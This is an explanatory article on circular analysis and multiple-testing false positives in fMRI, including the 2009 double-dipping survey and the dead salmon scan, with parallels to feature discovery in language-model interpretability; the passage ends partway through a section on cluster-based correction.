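# Circular analysis and false positives in neuroimaging, and what they imply for feature discovery in neural networks

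## What counts as a finding in a brain scan and in a neural network?

Circular analysis, or double dipping, is a statistical error in which researchers use the same data to choose what to analyse and to test it, which biases the result. Neuroscientists began arguing about it publicly in 2009. That year, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues reported in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* that 42% of the 134 brain-imaging papers they checked contained at least one such analysis. Another group scanned a dead salmon and found apparent brain activity, though because of a different mistake.

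Mechanistic interpretability, a younger field, tries to work out what goes on inside neural networks, the programs behind current AI language models. Like neuroimaging researchers, its researchers search very large numbers of internal parts for the few that respond to something of interest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the field has a problem like the one the dead salmon scan exposed, because several of its methods give plausible explanations even for networks whose weights (the numbers that training normally sets) are random. Judging that comparison requires knowing roughly what each field does before it reports a finding.

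### What a brain scan measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in the brain. When neurons in one area become more active, they use more energy, and nearby blood vessels widen and bring in more oxygenated blood. Oxygenated and deoxygenated blood have different magnetic properties, so the scanner's signal rises. The signal therefore measures neuronal activity indirectly, as Soares, Magalhães and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*. It is also slow, peaking about five or six seconds after a brief stimulus and taking about 12 seconds to return to its starting level.

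The scanner records one signal for each voxel, a box-shaped volume whose sides are millimetres long. A typical scan has on the order of 100,000 voxels. An image of the whole brain takes two or three seconds, according to *Functional MRI in the Investigation of Blast-Related Traumatic Brain Injury*, so ten minutes of scanning produce 200 to 300 measurements for each voxel.

Most claims in fMRI are about differences between conditions. Suppose a person in the scanner sees faces some of the time and houses the rest. Researchers use the timing of the pictures to predict the blood response in a voxel that reacts to faces, and do the same for houses. They then fit both predicted curves to a voxel's measured signal. The fit gives one number for faces and one for houses, and the difference between the two is the contrast. Dividing the contrast by its uncertainty gives a t-statistic, which is large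 when the difference is large compared with the noise.

The software repeats this at every voxel, a procedure that *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* describes as the gold standard of fMRI research. It then colours in the voxels whose t-statistic passes a threshold, so the familiar picture of a brain with a bright patch is a map of test results.

Researchers often focus on a chosen set of voxels, called a region of interest. They can define it from anatomy, before anyone has looked at the activity, or from a localizer, a separate scan used only to find the region in each person. *A scene with an invisible wall*, a study of how experience of moving through a place affects the brain's representation of it, used localizer runs that compared pictures of scenes with pictures of objects. Within an anatomical boundary, the researchers kept the 100 voxels with the strongest contrast. *Differential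 Brain Activity in Regions Linked to Visuospatial Processing During Landmark-Based Navigation* used the 40 adjoining voxels with the highest t-values around the peak in each half of the brain. A region of interest cuts the number of tests to a handful, but, as *Greater BOLD Variability in Older Compared with Younger Adults* points out, the analysis then misses any effects outside the region. Researchers can also define the region from the main scan, the same one that supplies the result, which can make the analysis circular.

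What counts as a finding also depends on the purpose of the scan. In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues distinguish finding the voxels that contain an effect from estimating how large the effect is. A scan may be good evidence that a region reacts more to faces than to houses but still give a poor estimate of how much more.

### The same search in a language model

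A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them, and then outputs a probability for every possible next token. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. A unit, often called a neuron, is one position in such a list at one layer. Researchers can record every activation exactly, for any text.

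In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) applied the localizer to language models almost unchanged. They used seven models and 67 points of English grammar, such as subject-verb agreement. For each point, they had 1,000 pairs of sentences, each with a grammatical sentence and a minimally different ungrammatical version.

To test whether the chosen units matter, they ran 500 of the pairs through the model, recorded how strongly each unit was active at the last token, and computed a t-statistic for the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then switched off the 1% of units with the highest scores and used the other 500 pairs to check how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Accuracy fell by 7.61% on average, against 1.68% when they switched off a random 1%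 of units. The drop varied widely between models, and was 20.91% in Gemma but 0.76% in DeepSeek.

Each model has between about 68,000 and 131,000 units (the number of layers times the width of each), a scale close to that of a brain scan.

In most searches of this kind, researchers record activations on a set of prompts, score every candidate, keep the best, describe what it does, and test the description. A candidate is anything the search could pick out, such as a voxel, a neuron or something larger. In the grammar study, the researchers had a description from the start, because they began with a concept and looked for units that matched it. Others begin with a component and ask what it does. They usually collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what those passages have in common, or have another language model look. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open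 Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that such a description is only a hypothesis until it is tested, and that the field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions.

A selection rule that keeps the top 1% of units, or the top 100 voxels, always returns something, even from noise. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) looks for units involved in reasoning about other people's minds. It instead keeps the units that pass a significance threshold after correction for the number of tests, a rule that can return no units.

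Single units are the simplest candidates, and interpretability has several other objects and tools that will come up again and again.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations, for example whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about the property, but this does not show that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues would use probes only to generate hypotheses.

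An attention head is a component that moves information between tokens. For each token, it assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mix of their information to it. A layer usually has many heads working in parallel.

One neuron in a neural network often reacts to several unrelated things. To address this, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few elements from a large learned dictionary. They hope that each element stands for one thing. A feature is such an element, or any other direction in the activations that researchers propose as standing for something. Sharkey and colleagues mention a dictionary for GPT-4 with 16 million elements.

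Ablation means switching a component off, commonly by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, and seeing how the output changes. It resembles the study of brain lesions, except that the researcher chooses the location and can undo the damage. Researchers need a baseline to judge the change in output, and *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) uses two, ablating random units and ablating the units least active during the task.

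A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. They typically find it by replacing components' activations and keeping the components whose replacement changes the result. They then check how closely the circuit alone reproduces the whole model's behaviour. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) prefers circuits to lists of components whose ablation harms performance, because a circuit should be sufficient for the task as well as necessary.

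### One neuron and eight sentences

Both fields use the same statistical terms when they test candidate findings, and an invented example can illustrate most of them. A researcher records one neuron's activations on eight sentences, four about cooking and four about other things. The activations are 2.1, 1.8, 2.6 and 1.9 on the cooking sentences, and 0.7, 1.1, 1.4 and 0.8 on the others. The averages are 2.1 and 1.0, so the neuron looks as if it responds to cooking.

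The null hypothesis is that a sentence's topic makes no difference to its number, and the cooking sentences got the high numbers by luck. If so, every way of assigning the four "cooking" labels to the eight numbers is equally likely. There are 70 ways, and only one puts all four labels on the largest numbers, as happened here. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Counting only differences in favour of cooking, it is 1/70, or about 0.014.

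A p-value below 0.05 is commonly considered significant. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A false positive is a result that passes the test although the null hypothesis is true. With a threshold of 0.05, a sound test lets this happen by chance in at most 5% of the cases where there is nothing to find.

The effect size is how big the difference is, here 1.1 units of activation, or roughly 3.3 times the typical spread within each group of sentences. A small p-value doesn't guarantee a large effect. With a million sentences, a difference of 0.01 could have a tiny p-value and still be too small to matter.

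Now suppose the researcher had scored thousands of neurons on these eight sentences and picked this one because it had the largest difference. The eight sentences are the selection data. To find out what the neuron really does, the researcher needs held-out test data, meaning sentences that played no part in the choice. If the difference shrinks from 1.1 to 0.2 on many new sentences, most of the original difference was probably luck.

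When data are scarce, researchers use cross-validation. They divide the data into parts, make the selection using all parts but one, test it on the remaining part, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also checked whether their selection was stable by choosing the top 1% of units separately on each half of the sentence pairs. The two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the point of grammar. When they used only grammatical sentences and labeled half of them "ungrammatical", the overlap was 1.03%.

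### Four different problems

A finding can pass a test like these and still be wrong, or mean much less than it seems to. People tend to confuse four problems that can cause this, partly because one study can have several of them at once. The problems need different remedies. For example, testing a neuron on new sentences would show whether it scored highest by chance, but would not fix a badly chosen comparison.

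1. In same-data selection, which is the circular analysis of the opening paragraph, researchers choose a candidate because it shows an effect in some data and then test that effect on the same data, so the luck that got the candidate chosen counts again as evidence for it.
2. With many tests, rare accidents become common: a p-value of 1/70 is unusual for one neuron, but a search through 70,000 neurons that have nothing to do with cooking should turn up about 1,000 of them.
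3. With the wrong baseline, a result beats a comparison that was too easy, as when a probe does far better than a coin toss but would do nearly as well on a random-network control, the same architecture with random numbers in place of some or all of the learned weights.
4. Under non-identifiability, several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, for example two different circuits that each reproduce the model's behaviour, and more evidence of the same kind will not decide between them.

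## Why does testing on the data used for selection mislead?

A measured effect is the true effect plus noise. The noise is as likely to raise a measurement as to lower it, so it averages out over many measurements. It no longer averages out when a researcher keeps only the high measurements. A measurement can be high because the true effect is large or because noise raised it, and a cut-off can't separate the two. The selected measurements therefore contain more upward than downward noise, and an estimate made from them is too high on average.

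### How large the bias is

Let θ be the true effect in one voxel, and let σ be the standard error, the typical size of the noise in the estimate. If the noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the estimate is

x = θ + σz

where z is a random draw from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and spread 1. The researcher keeps the voxel only if x is above a threshold c, which happens when z is above a = (c − θ)/σ.

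The bias depends on the average of z among the draws above a. Write φ(a) for the height of the standard bell curve at a, and 1 − Φ(a) for the area under the curve to the right of a, which is the probability of passing. Adding up every value of z above a, each weighted by how likely it is, gives exactly φ(a). Dividing by the probability of passing turns this sum into an average, so

average selected estimate = θ + σ × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a))

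The second term is the bias. It is always positive, and it is largest when the true effect lies far below the threshold.

If σ is 1, so that effects are measured in standard errors, a threshold of 3.09 corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.001. For a voxel with no effect, the height of the curve at the threshold is 0.00337 and the area beyond it is 0.00100, so the average selected estimate is about 3.4. For a voxel with a true effect of 2, a is 1.09 and the ratio of height to area is 0.220/0.138, or about 1.6. Adding the true effect gives an average selected estimate of about 3.6.

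| True effect | Chance of passing | Average estimate if it passes | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.37 | 3.37 |
| 2 | 13.8% | 3.60 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 81.9% | 4.32 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 6.01 | 0.01 |

After selection, a voxel with no effect looks almost the same as a voxel with a real effect of two standard errors. The strong effects in the bottom rows are hardly inflated, because they would have passed selection anyway. Testing on the data used for selection can therefore be harmless in one study and produce the entire result in another.

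Selection invalidates the significance test as well as the estimate. Suppose a scan has 100,000 voxels and none of them has an effect. About 100 will pass the threshold of 3.09 by chance. If the researcher tests those 100 again on the same data, all of them will pass again because the calculation and the data haven't changed. In a new scan, only about five would pass even the looser threshold of p < 0.05. The second test on the original data is misleading because a p-value is calculated as if the estimate could have fallen anywhere on the bell curve, but the researcher has already discarded every estimate below 3.09.

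Here the large number of tests produced the 100 lucky voxels, and testing them on the same data makes them look confirmed.

Averaging over the selected voxels makes the problem worse. Normally, averaging 100 voxels cancels most of the noise, and if their noise is independent, the standard error falls from 1 to 0.1. But the noise in the selected voxels is all positive, so the average stays at 3.37, which is now about 34 standard errors above zero. The figure would be smaller in a real brain, where neighbouring voxels share some of their noise.

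Selecting a fixed share of candidates creates the same bias. When the estimates are pure noise, the top 1% average 2.67 standard errors above zero.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues object to using the same data for selection and testing only when the result is not independent of the selection under the null hypothesis. This means that even if there were no effect, you could use the fact that a voxel had been chosen to help predict its test result. If a researcher picks the amygdala from an anatomical atlas, the choice is unrelated to the test result under the null hypothesis, so the researcher can test the amygdala on all the data. If the researcher picks the voxels whose responses to faces and houses differ most and then tests for that difference in the same data, the selection makes a positive result more likely even when there is no effect.

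*Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2010) uses a shorter definition, under which an analysis is circular if it uses data selected for showing the effect of interest "or a related effect". In most of the less obvious cases, the data were selected for showing a related effect.

### Decoding a task from random numbers

In the 2009 paper, Kriegeskorte and colleagues tested two common analyses on artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. The first is meant to decode what a person is seeing or doing from the pattern of activity across many voxels.

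In the real experiment behind it, people looked at pictures of objects from several categories. In one task they judged whether the object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant. The researchers wanted to know whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, which is involved in recognising objects, carried information about the object's category and about the task.

The analysis had four steps:

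1. Using all the scanning runs, they compared every pair of conditions (a condition being one category combined with one task) and kept each voxel in which any comparison reached p < 0.001, without correcting for the number of tests.
2. They divided the runs, with the odd-numbered ones for training and the even-numbered ones for testing.
3. In each half, they averaged the activity for each condition, which gave one pattern per condition.
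4. For each pair of conditions, they took a pattern from the test half and gave it the label of whichever training pattern it correlated with more strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Accuracy was above 90% for both category and task, significantly better than chance. The researchers then ran the same four steps on randomly generated numbers and got equivalent results.

Choosing the voxels using data independent of the test data reduced accuracy on the random numbers to chance. In the real scans, accuracy for the task also dropped to chance, while accuracy for the category fell to about 75% but remained significant, in line with an earlier study. The first analysis had therefore exaggerated a real effect for the category and produced a false one for the task, and the two could not be told apart from the accuracies alone.

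The split into odd and even runs gave no protection because the even runs had already helped to choose the voxels, even though the classifier never trained on them. Some voxels with no effect will have an estimate from all the runs that passes the threshold of 3.09. Each such estimate is the average of an odd-run estimate and an even-run estimate. If the overall estimates of these voxels average 3.37, the even-run estimates must also average 3.37, since the odd and even runs had the same influence on the selection. An estimate from half the data has a standard error larger by a factor of √2, so 3.37 is about 2.4 of its standard errors. In a selected voxel that contains only noise, the even-run estimate would pass a one-sided test at the 0.05 level about 84% of the time.

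When a researcher selects voxels using all the data, some get in because their noise favours condition A in both the odd and even runs, and others because it favours condition B in both. Together they form a pattern that appears to replicate, and a classifier trained on one half of the runs will detect it in the other. Cross-validation fails in the same way if the researcher selects the voxels once from all the data, instead of selecting them from the training data in each round.

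### A real region with a false difference

Kriegeskorte and colleagues designed their other demonstration to show that selection can mislead even with a proper correction for thousands of tests. The decoding example used a fairly lax threshold, so a reader might blame its result on the missing correction alone.

They simulated a brain volume of 30 by 30 by 20 voxels, measured at 200 time points, with four conditions, A, B, C and D. They placed an active region of 100 voxels in the middle. It responded equally to A and B and not at all to C and D. They added random noise and smoothed the data slightly across neighbouring voxels.

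To find the region, they mapped the contrast A − D. They selected clusters of voxels that passed p < 0.0001 and were large enough to keep the familywise error rate (the probability of at least one false positive anywhere in the volume) below 5%. This located the true region. They then used the same data to average the signal over the selected voxels and test A − B.

The true value of A − B was zero, so a sound test should have been significant at the 0.05 level in about 5 of 100 simulations. It was significant in 20. At the 0.01 level, it was significant in 9, when about 1 would be expected. With only 100 simulations, the true false-positive rate at the 0.05 level could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 29%, but it is clearly not 5%. The rate would also change with the size of the region and the amount of noise. The researchers saw no such distortion in an example where they defined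 the region from independent data.

The error arises at the edge of the region, where the outline on the map did not exactly match the true one. Some voxels just outside the active area were included because noise made A look high or D look low, and some voxels inside it were left out because their noise did the opposite. The noise in the marked region was therefore biased upward in condition A, which also inflates A − B. If the noise is equally large in each condition and independent between them, half of any excess in A − D carries over to A − B. A contrast between B and C would be unaffected because it shares no condition with A − D.

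Correcting for many tests supports the claim that there is activation somewhere. It doesn't guarantee that the marked voxels are exactly the active ones, or that their average is a fair measure of how the region responds. Kriegeskorte and colleagues treat the marked region as a new, more specific hypothesis, generated from the map but not yet tested.

A graph drawn from the same data used to select a region shows bars that are too high, even if it reports no p-value. Researchers sometimes defend such graphs as purely descriptive, but the plotted values are themselves biased, which is why a test on them is invalid. A scatterplot of selected data can even hide outliers, because selection also favours voxels in which the remaining points happen to lie close to the line. This matters for correlations between brain activity and personality, the subject of a separate dispute in 2009.

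The distortion was much milder here than in the decoding example. Voxels in a region of interest have to form a connected cluster, and smoothing makes neighbouring voxels alike, so the region can't fit the noise nearly as closely as a scattered set of individually selected voxels can. The bias also grows with the number of candidates and with the noise in each.

### Selecting on one contrast and testing another

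Researchers often try to avoid the problem by selecting voxels with one contrast and testing them with another. For example, they might select voxels that respond strongly to A and B together (A + B), then test whether those voxels respond more to A than to B (A − B). The contrast weights, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their corresponding entries sum to zero (1 − 1 = 0).

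Selecting on A + B and testing A − B is legitimate when the two estimates are independent, and it lets the researcher use all the data for both steps. But orthogonal weights don't guarantee independent estimates. The covariance between the noise in A + B and the noise in A − B equals the variance of the noise in A minus the variance of the noise in B. It is zero only if researchers measured A and B equally precisely.

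Suppose an experiment has 100 trials of A and 25 of B, and the noise on a single trial has a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the mean response is 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B. If no voxel responds to either condition and the researcher keeps the top 1% on A + B, the selected voxels will have an average sum of about 0.60. The noise in B's mean has four times the variance of the noise in A's, so B contributes four fifths of that sum, about 0.48, and A contributes 0.12. In the selected voxels, A − B therefore averages −0.36, which is 1.6 standard errors below its true value of zero.

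Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated this by simulating 200,000 voxels of pure noise and keeping the 1% with the highest A + B. Among those voxels, A − B stayed centred on zero when the design was balanced and the noise was independent from one time point to the next. It shifted away from zero when one condition was repeated more often than the other, or when noise at different time points was substantially dependent. The second case matters because fMRI noise persists from one image to the next.

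For an ordinary least-squares fit with independent noise, the general condition for an unbiased test is

cₛᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ cₜ = 0

Here cₛ and cₜ are the weights of the selection contrast and the test contrast, and X is the design matrix, a table of the predicted response to each experimental condition at each time point. When the noise depends on time, the mathematical condition needs further terms. Kriegeskorte and colleagues think the resulting bias may often be small in fMRI, especially when experimental conditions come in long blocks, but they advise researchers to check.

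An ordinary experiment can fail this condition. Suppose the blocks of pictures run in the order faces, places, faces, objects, so faces get as much time as the other two categories combined. A researcher selects all voxels that respond to pictures in general, then compares faces with the average of places and objects. The selection and test contrasts have orthogonal weights, but the test is still biased. Because the estimates for places and objects are noisier, the response to faces will look weaker by comparison than it is, as explained above.

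Selecting voxels with a test that has no preferred direction is also unsafe. An omnibus F test selects voxels in which the conditions explain a significant part of the signal, whatever the direction of the effects. In the simplest case, where researchers compare stimulation with rest, this drops every voxel whose estimate is close to zero. The remaining estimates are strongly positive or strongly negative, so a later t-test on the same data gives too many false positives in both directions.

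### Weighting, sorting and subgroups

Choosing voxels amounts to giving each one a weight of 1 or 0. A linear classifier multiplies the activity in each voxel by a weight that can take any value, adds up the results, and assigns the pattern to one condition or the other depending on whether the total passes a cut-off. Because its weights aren't limited to 1 or 0, they can fit the noise more closely.

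How closely a linear classifier can fit its training data depends on how many voxels there are for each pattern. A straight line can divide three points on a plane into any two groups, unless the points all lie on one line. In general, a flat boundary can divide n points in n − 1 dimensions into any two groups, barring coincidences in their positions. So with 100 voxels (dimensions) and 100 patterns (points), a linear classifier can reach 100% accuracy on its training data even when the data are random. This is why researchers test classifiers on separate data, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no case in systems neuroscience where they had failed to. They argue that testing selected voxels on the selection data is essentially the same error as testing a classifier on its training data, though usually milder.

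Sorting data can mislead as much as selecting it. In another simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues gave 500 simulated neurons random responses to four conditions. They grouped the neurons by the condition that drew the highest response, then plotted each group's average response. Every group appeared to have a strong and highly significant preference. If a neuron's four responses are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the highest averages 1.03 and the other three average −0.34. In a version with seven conditions, they matched each neuron to the best-fitting of seven smooth tuning curves and obtained a family of convincing tuning curves from noise.

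Dividing neurons into subgroups after an experiment causes a related error, known as regression to the mean. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes a study that measures how fast neurons fire before and after an intervention. The average firing rate doesn't change, but the researchers notice that some neurons sped up and others slowed down. They divide the neurons by initial firing rate and find that the slow ones sped up while the fast ones slowed down. The difference between the groups is statistically significant, but it could appear in pure noise.

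In a simple example, every neuron truly fires 10 times a second, and a researcher measures each one twice, with noise that has a standard deviation of 2. If the researcher splits the neurons at the median of the first measurement, the "fast" group will average 11.6 in that measurement and the "slow" group 8.4. The noise in the second measurement is unrelated to the split, so both groups will then average 10. The fast group will appear to have slowed and the slow group to have sped up, each by 1.6, even though no neuron's true rate changed. In practice, neurons also differ in their true rates, so the groups would move only part of the way towards each other.

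Makin and Orban de Xivry describe a variant with no subgroup. Researchers correlate the firing rate after an intervention with the change in firing rate (after minus before). The "after" measurement is part of both quantities, so a neuron that happens to fire fast the second time also shows a large increase. If the two measurements are independent noise of equal variance, the expected correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71, which many researchers would consider a strong result.

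### How common is it?

The 42% figure comes from a survey by Kriegeskorte and colleagues of all the fMRI papers published in *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2008. Of the 134 papers, 57 contained at least one analysis in which the selection was not independent of the result. Another 20 gave too little information to tell, and the survey found no such analysis in the remaining 57. It did not count analyses in the supplementary materials.

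The 57 papers were not necessarily wrong. A paper counted if it contained at least one circular analysis, even if its main claim rested on something else, and the survey could not measure how large the distortions were. Kriegeskorte and colleagues thought the distortions might be small in many cases and did not believe that all the main claims were incorrect. They had the impression, not based on a count, that the worst forms are the rarest. They considered testing a classifier on its own training data to be rare and extreme, and they thought averaging over a region defined from the same data was very widespread but less harmful.

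They also thought circular analysis persists partly because it makes results look cleaner and closer to the hypothesis, which makes them easier to publish. This can happen without anyone intending it.

Later evidence is patchy. Ten years on, Button (2019), in *Double dipping revisited*, asked whether the practice was a thing of the past and answered no or, more optimistically, "not yet". She gives no new count, but she notes that the average fMRI study in 2015 still had only 19 participants, so setting some aside for a separate test would have greatly reduced statistical power.

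*Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, a 2020 review of 86 imaging studies of aphasia (the loss of language after brain damage), lists ten in which the region of interest was circular. Two defined the region from the same data that they then compared within it. The other eight defined it in one group of people and then compared that group with another. If healthy volunteers supply the region, for instance, it will include voxels where noise raised their signal, and patients will look less active than they are. Ten of 86 is about 12%, well below the 2009 figure. The two numbers don't show a decline, though, because they come from different literatures and the 2020 reviewers were checking for many kinds of flaws.

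Circularity can also occur outside fMRI and in choices other than which voxels to test. In *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, Makin, Tyson-Carr and colleagues (2022) audited 40 of their own projects that used EEG, which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They discuss the practice of choosing the time window for a test after looking at the difference between the two conditions' curves. This favors stretches of time where the curves happen to lie far apart, just as circular voxel selection favors voxels that stand out by chance.

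A much larger estimate sometimes given for circular analysis concerns a different problem, the use of the wrong baseline. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that circular analysis affected more than 3,000 studies in his field over a decade. He distinguishes circular analysis of noise, which is double dipping, from circular analysis of knowledge, in which researchers compare a new idea with a model so weak that the idea is almost certain to look better. His estimate covers only the second kind.

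## How did a dead salmon appear to respond to photographs?

The dead salmon appeared to respond because the researchers tested thousands of voxels and accepted every one that passed a threshold meant for a single test, as many fMRI studies of people did at the time. This was a multiple-testing error rather than double dipping, because they tested each voxel only once.

### The scan

Bennett, Baird and colleagues described the experiment first on a poster, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), and later in an article of the same title. They scanned one dead Atlantic salmon, about 18 inches long and 3.8 pounds in weight. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion the person in each photograph must have been feeling. Ten seconds of photographs alternated with 12 seconds of rest. The scanner took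 140 images in just under six minutes.

They then analysed the scan with ordinary software, as if it came from a person. At each voxel they computed a t-statistic for the difference between photographs and rest. They counted a voxel as active if its t-statistic was above 3.15 (p < 0.001) and it belonged to a cluster of at least three voxels.

Bennett and colleagues found that 16 of 8,064 voxels were significant. Several of them formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the fish's brain cavity, and a smaller cluster appeared in the spinal column.

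The researchers searched 8,064 voxels in the salmon scan, though retellings sometimes say 65,000 or 130,000. The figure of 130,000 comes from their work, but it is the number of voxels in a typical fMRI volume, and they said 60,000 of those represent the human brain.

When Bennett and colleagues repeated the analysis with two standard corrections for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even when they relaxed the threshold for both corrections from the usual 5% to 25%.

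### Why noise produced a cluster

In 8,064 voxels of pure noise, about eight should pass a sound test at p < 0.001. If the voxels were independent, the probability that at least one passes would be

1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴ ≈ 0.9997

so a scan of a dead fish with no active voxels at all would have been the surprising result. Soares and colleagues note that p < 0.001 without correction was a common standard in early fMRI. It looks strict because it is 50 times stricter than the 0.05 that most sciences use, but a brain scan involves far more than 50 tests.

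The salmon had 16 significant voxels, twice the expected number. If voxels were independent and p-values accurate, 16 or more would turn up in only about 1% of scans, but neither condition held. Noise in fMRI persists from one image to the next, so 140 images contain less information than 140 independent measurements. The researchers filtered out slow drift but made no further allowance for this persistence, which probably made some t-statistics too large. Neighbouring voxels also share noise, so false positives occur in groups. Grouping doesn't change the average number per scan, but it makes an unusually high count more likely.

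Shared noise also explains why the false positives looked like a patch of brain activity. The probability that three particular neighbouring voxels all pass at p < 0.001 by chance would be one in a billion if their noise were independent, and you would be right to take the group seriously. If their noise were identical, the probability would be one in 1,000, the same as for a single voxel. Real neighbouring voxels share some of their noise, so the probability is somewhere in between.

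Part of the similarity is natural, and part comes from smoothing. Smoothing software replaces each voxel's value with a weighted average of the values around it, which reduces noise and makes different brains easier to compare. The salmon study used a bell-shaped filter 8 mm wide at half its height. A ball 8 mm across has a volume of about 268 cubic millimetres, more than three times the volume of the cluster in the salmon's brain cavity, so one local burst of noise could have produced the entire cluster.

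### Correcting for the number of tests

Researchers have two main ways to limit false positives in a large set of tests, and they promise different things.

One way to limit false positives is to control the familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive anywhere in the set of tests. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the desired rate by the number of tests. For the salmon, a familywise rate of 5% would require a p-value below 0.05/8,064, or about 0.000006. The method works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. Here the sum is 8,064 × 0.000006, or about 0.05.

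Bonferroni is stricter than it needs to be, though, when tests are correlated. A hundred voxels that rise and fall together amount to something like one test, but the correction counts them as a hundred, so it misses real effects. fMRI software therefore often uses random field theory, the mathematics of smooth random surfaces. The software estimates how smooth the image is and calculates how high the tallest peak of noise should be at that smoothness. Bennett and colleagues used this method for their familywise correction.

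The other way is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported discoveries. A researcher who reports 1,000 voxels at a false discovery rate of 5% accepts that, on average, up to about 50 of them will be false, and doesn't know which ones. In return, the researcher finds more of the real effects.

The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure:

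1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank k the limit k × q/m, where q is the desired false discovery rate.
3. Find the largest rank whose p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Report that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

Here is a list of ten invented p-values, with both rates set at 5%. The Bonferroni limit is 0.005 for every test. The Benjamini-Hochberg limit starts at 0.005 and rises by 0.005 with each rank.

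| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Within limit? | Bonferroni | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Report | Report |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Report | Report |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No | – | Report |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | – | Report |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.025 | Yes | – | Report |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | – | – |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.035 | No | – | – |
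| 8 | 0.38 | 0.040 | No | – | – |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.045 | No | – | – |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.050 | No | – | – |

Without correction, six results would count as significant. Two remain significant with the Bonferroni correction and five with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The third p-value is above its limit, but Benjamini-Hochberg still counts it as significant because the fifth is within its limit.

The limits come from estimating what share of the reported results are false. If the researcher reports everything with a p-value up to 0.022, ten tests of pure noise would produce 10 × 0.022 = 0.22 false positives on average. Five results meet that cut-off, so the estimated false share is 0.22/5, or 4.4%. Raising the cut-off to 0.041 would add one result but increase the estimate to 0.41/6, or 6.8%, which is too high. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent, and under some common kinds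 of positive dependence.

The same estimate explains why none of the salmon's voxels remained significant after the false discovery rate was controlled. At p < 0.001, noise alone should produce about eight significant voxels, and the researchers found 16. The estimated false share is therefore about half, well above even the relaxed limit of 25%. Because every discovery in a dead fish is false, limiting the false discovery rate here also limits the probability of finding any significant voxels.

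### What the salmon did not show

The salmon experiment shows that a common way of reporting fMRI results does not protect against noise. It does not show that fMRI doesn't work, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. One scan of one fish can't measure how often noise gets reported as brain activity. The corrections that removed the false activity were already available in all the major software packages.

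Most published papers were correcting for multiple comparisons. Bennett and colleagues checked the 2008 volumes of five journals and found corrections in 74% of the relevant papers in *NeuroImage* and between 60% and 75% in the other four. Their counts add up to 347 of 490 papers, or 71%. At one conference poster session, however, only 9 of 42 presenters had used corrections. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* looked more broadly at 241 studies published between 2007 and 2012 and found that 41% reported no formal correction.

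Many researchers who skipped the formal correction used a rule of thumb, such as p < 0.005 with a minimum cluster size of ten voxels. Bennett and colleagues object that the same rule can't be right for both 15,000 and 45,000 voxels, and they cite a simulation in which this rule produced clusters from random noise almost every time. They also mention researchers who corrected some contrasts but not others, depending on the results. This is worse than applying a fixed lax rule because readers can't tell how many false positives to expect.

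They distinguish their point from the problem of choosing a region and testing it on the same data, which correction does not fix. They also make an exception to correction when a researcher uses a lenient threshold to choose a region and then tests that region on separate data.

### Correction with the wrong model of noise

The salmon showed why neuroimaging studies need to correct for multiple tests, but a correction is only reliable if it rests on an accurate calculation of what noise alone can produce. For the most popular method, that calculation turned out to be wrong.

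The popular method tests clusters of voxels instead of individual voxels. The researcher first sets a cluster-defining threshold, for example p < 0.01 or p < 0.001 at each voxel, and groups the adjoining voxels that pass. The software then calculates how large a cluster must be for noise to produce one that size anywhere in the brain in only 5% of studies, and discards the smaller clusters. The method relies on noise being less likely to push two neighbouring voxels over a threshold than one, as *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains. It detects broad, weak activity that a voxel-by-voxel test would miss.

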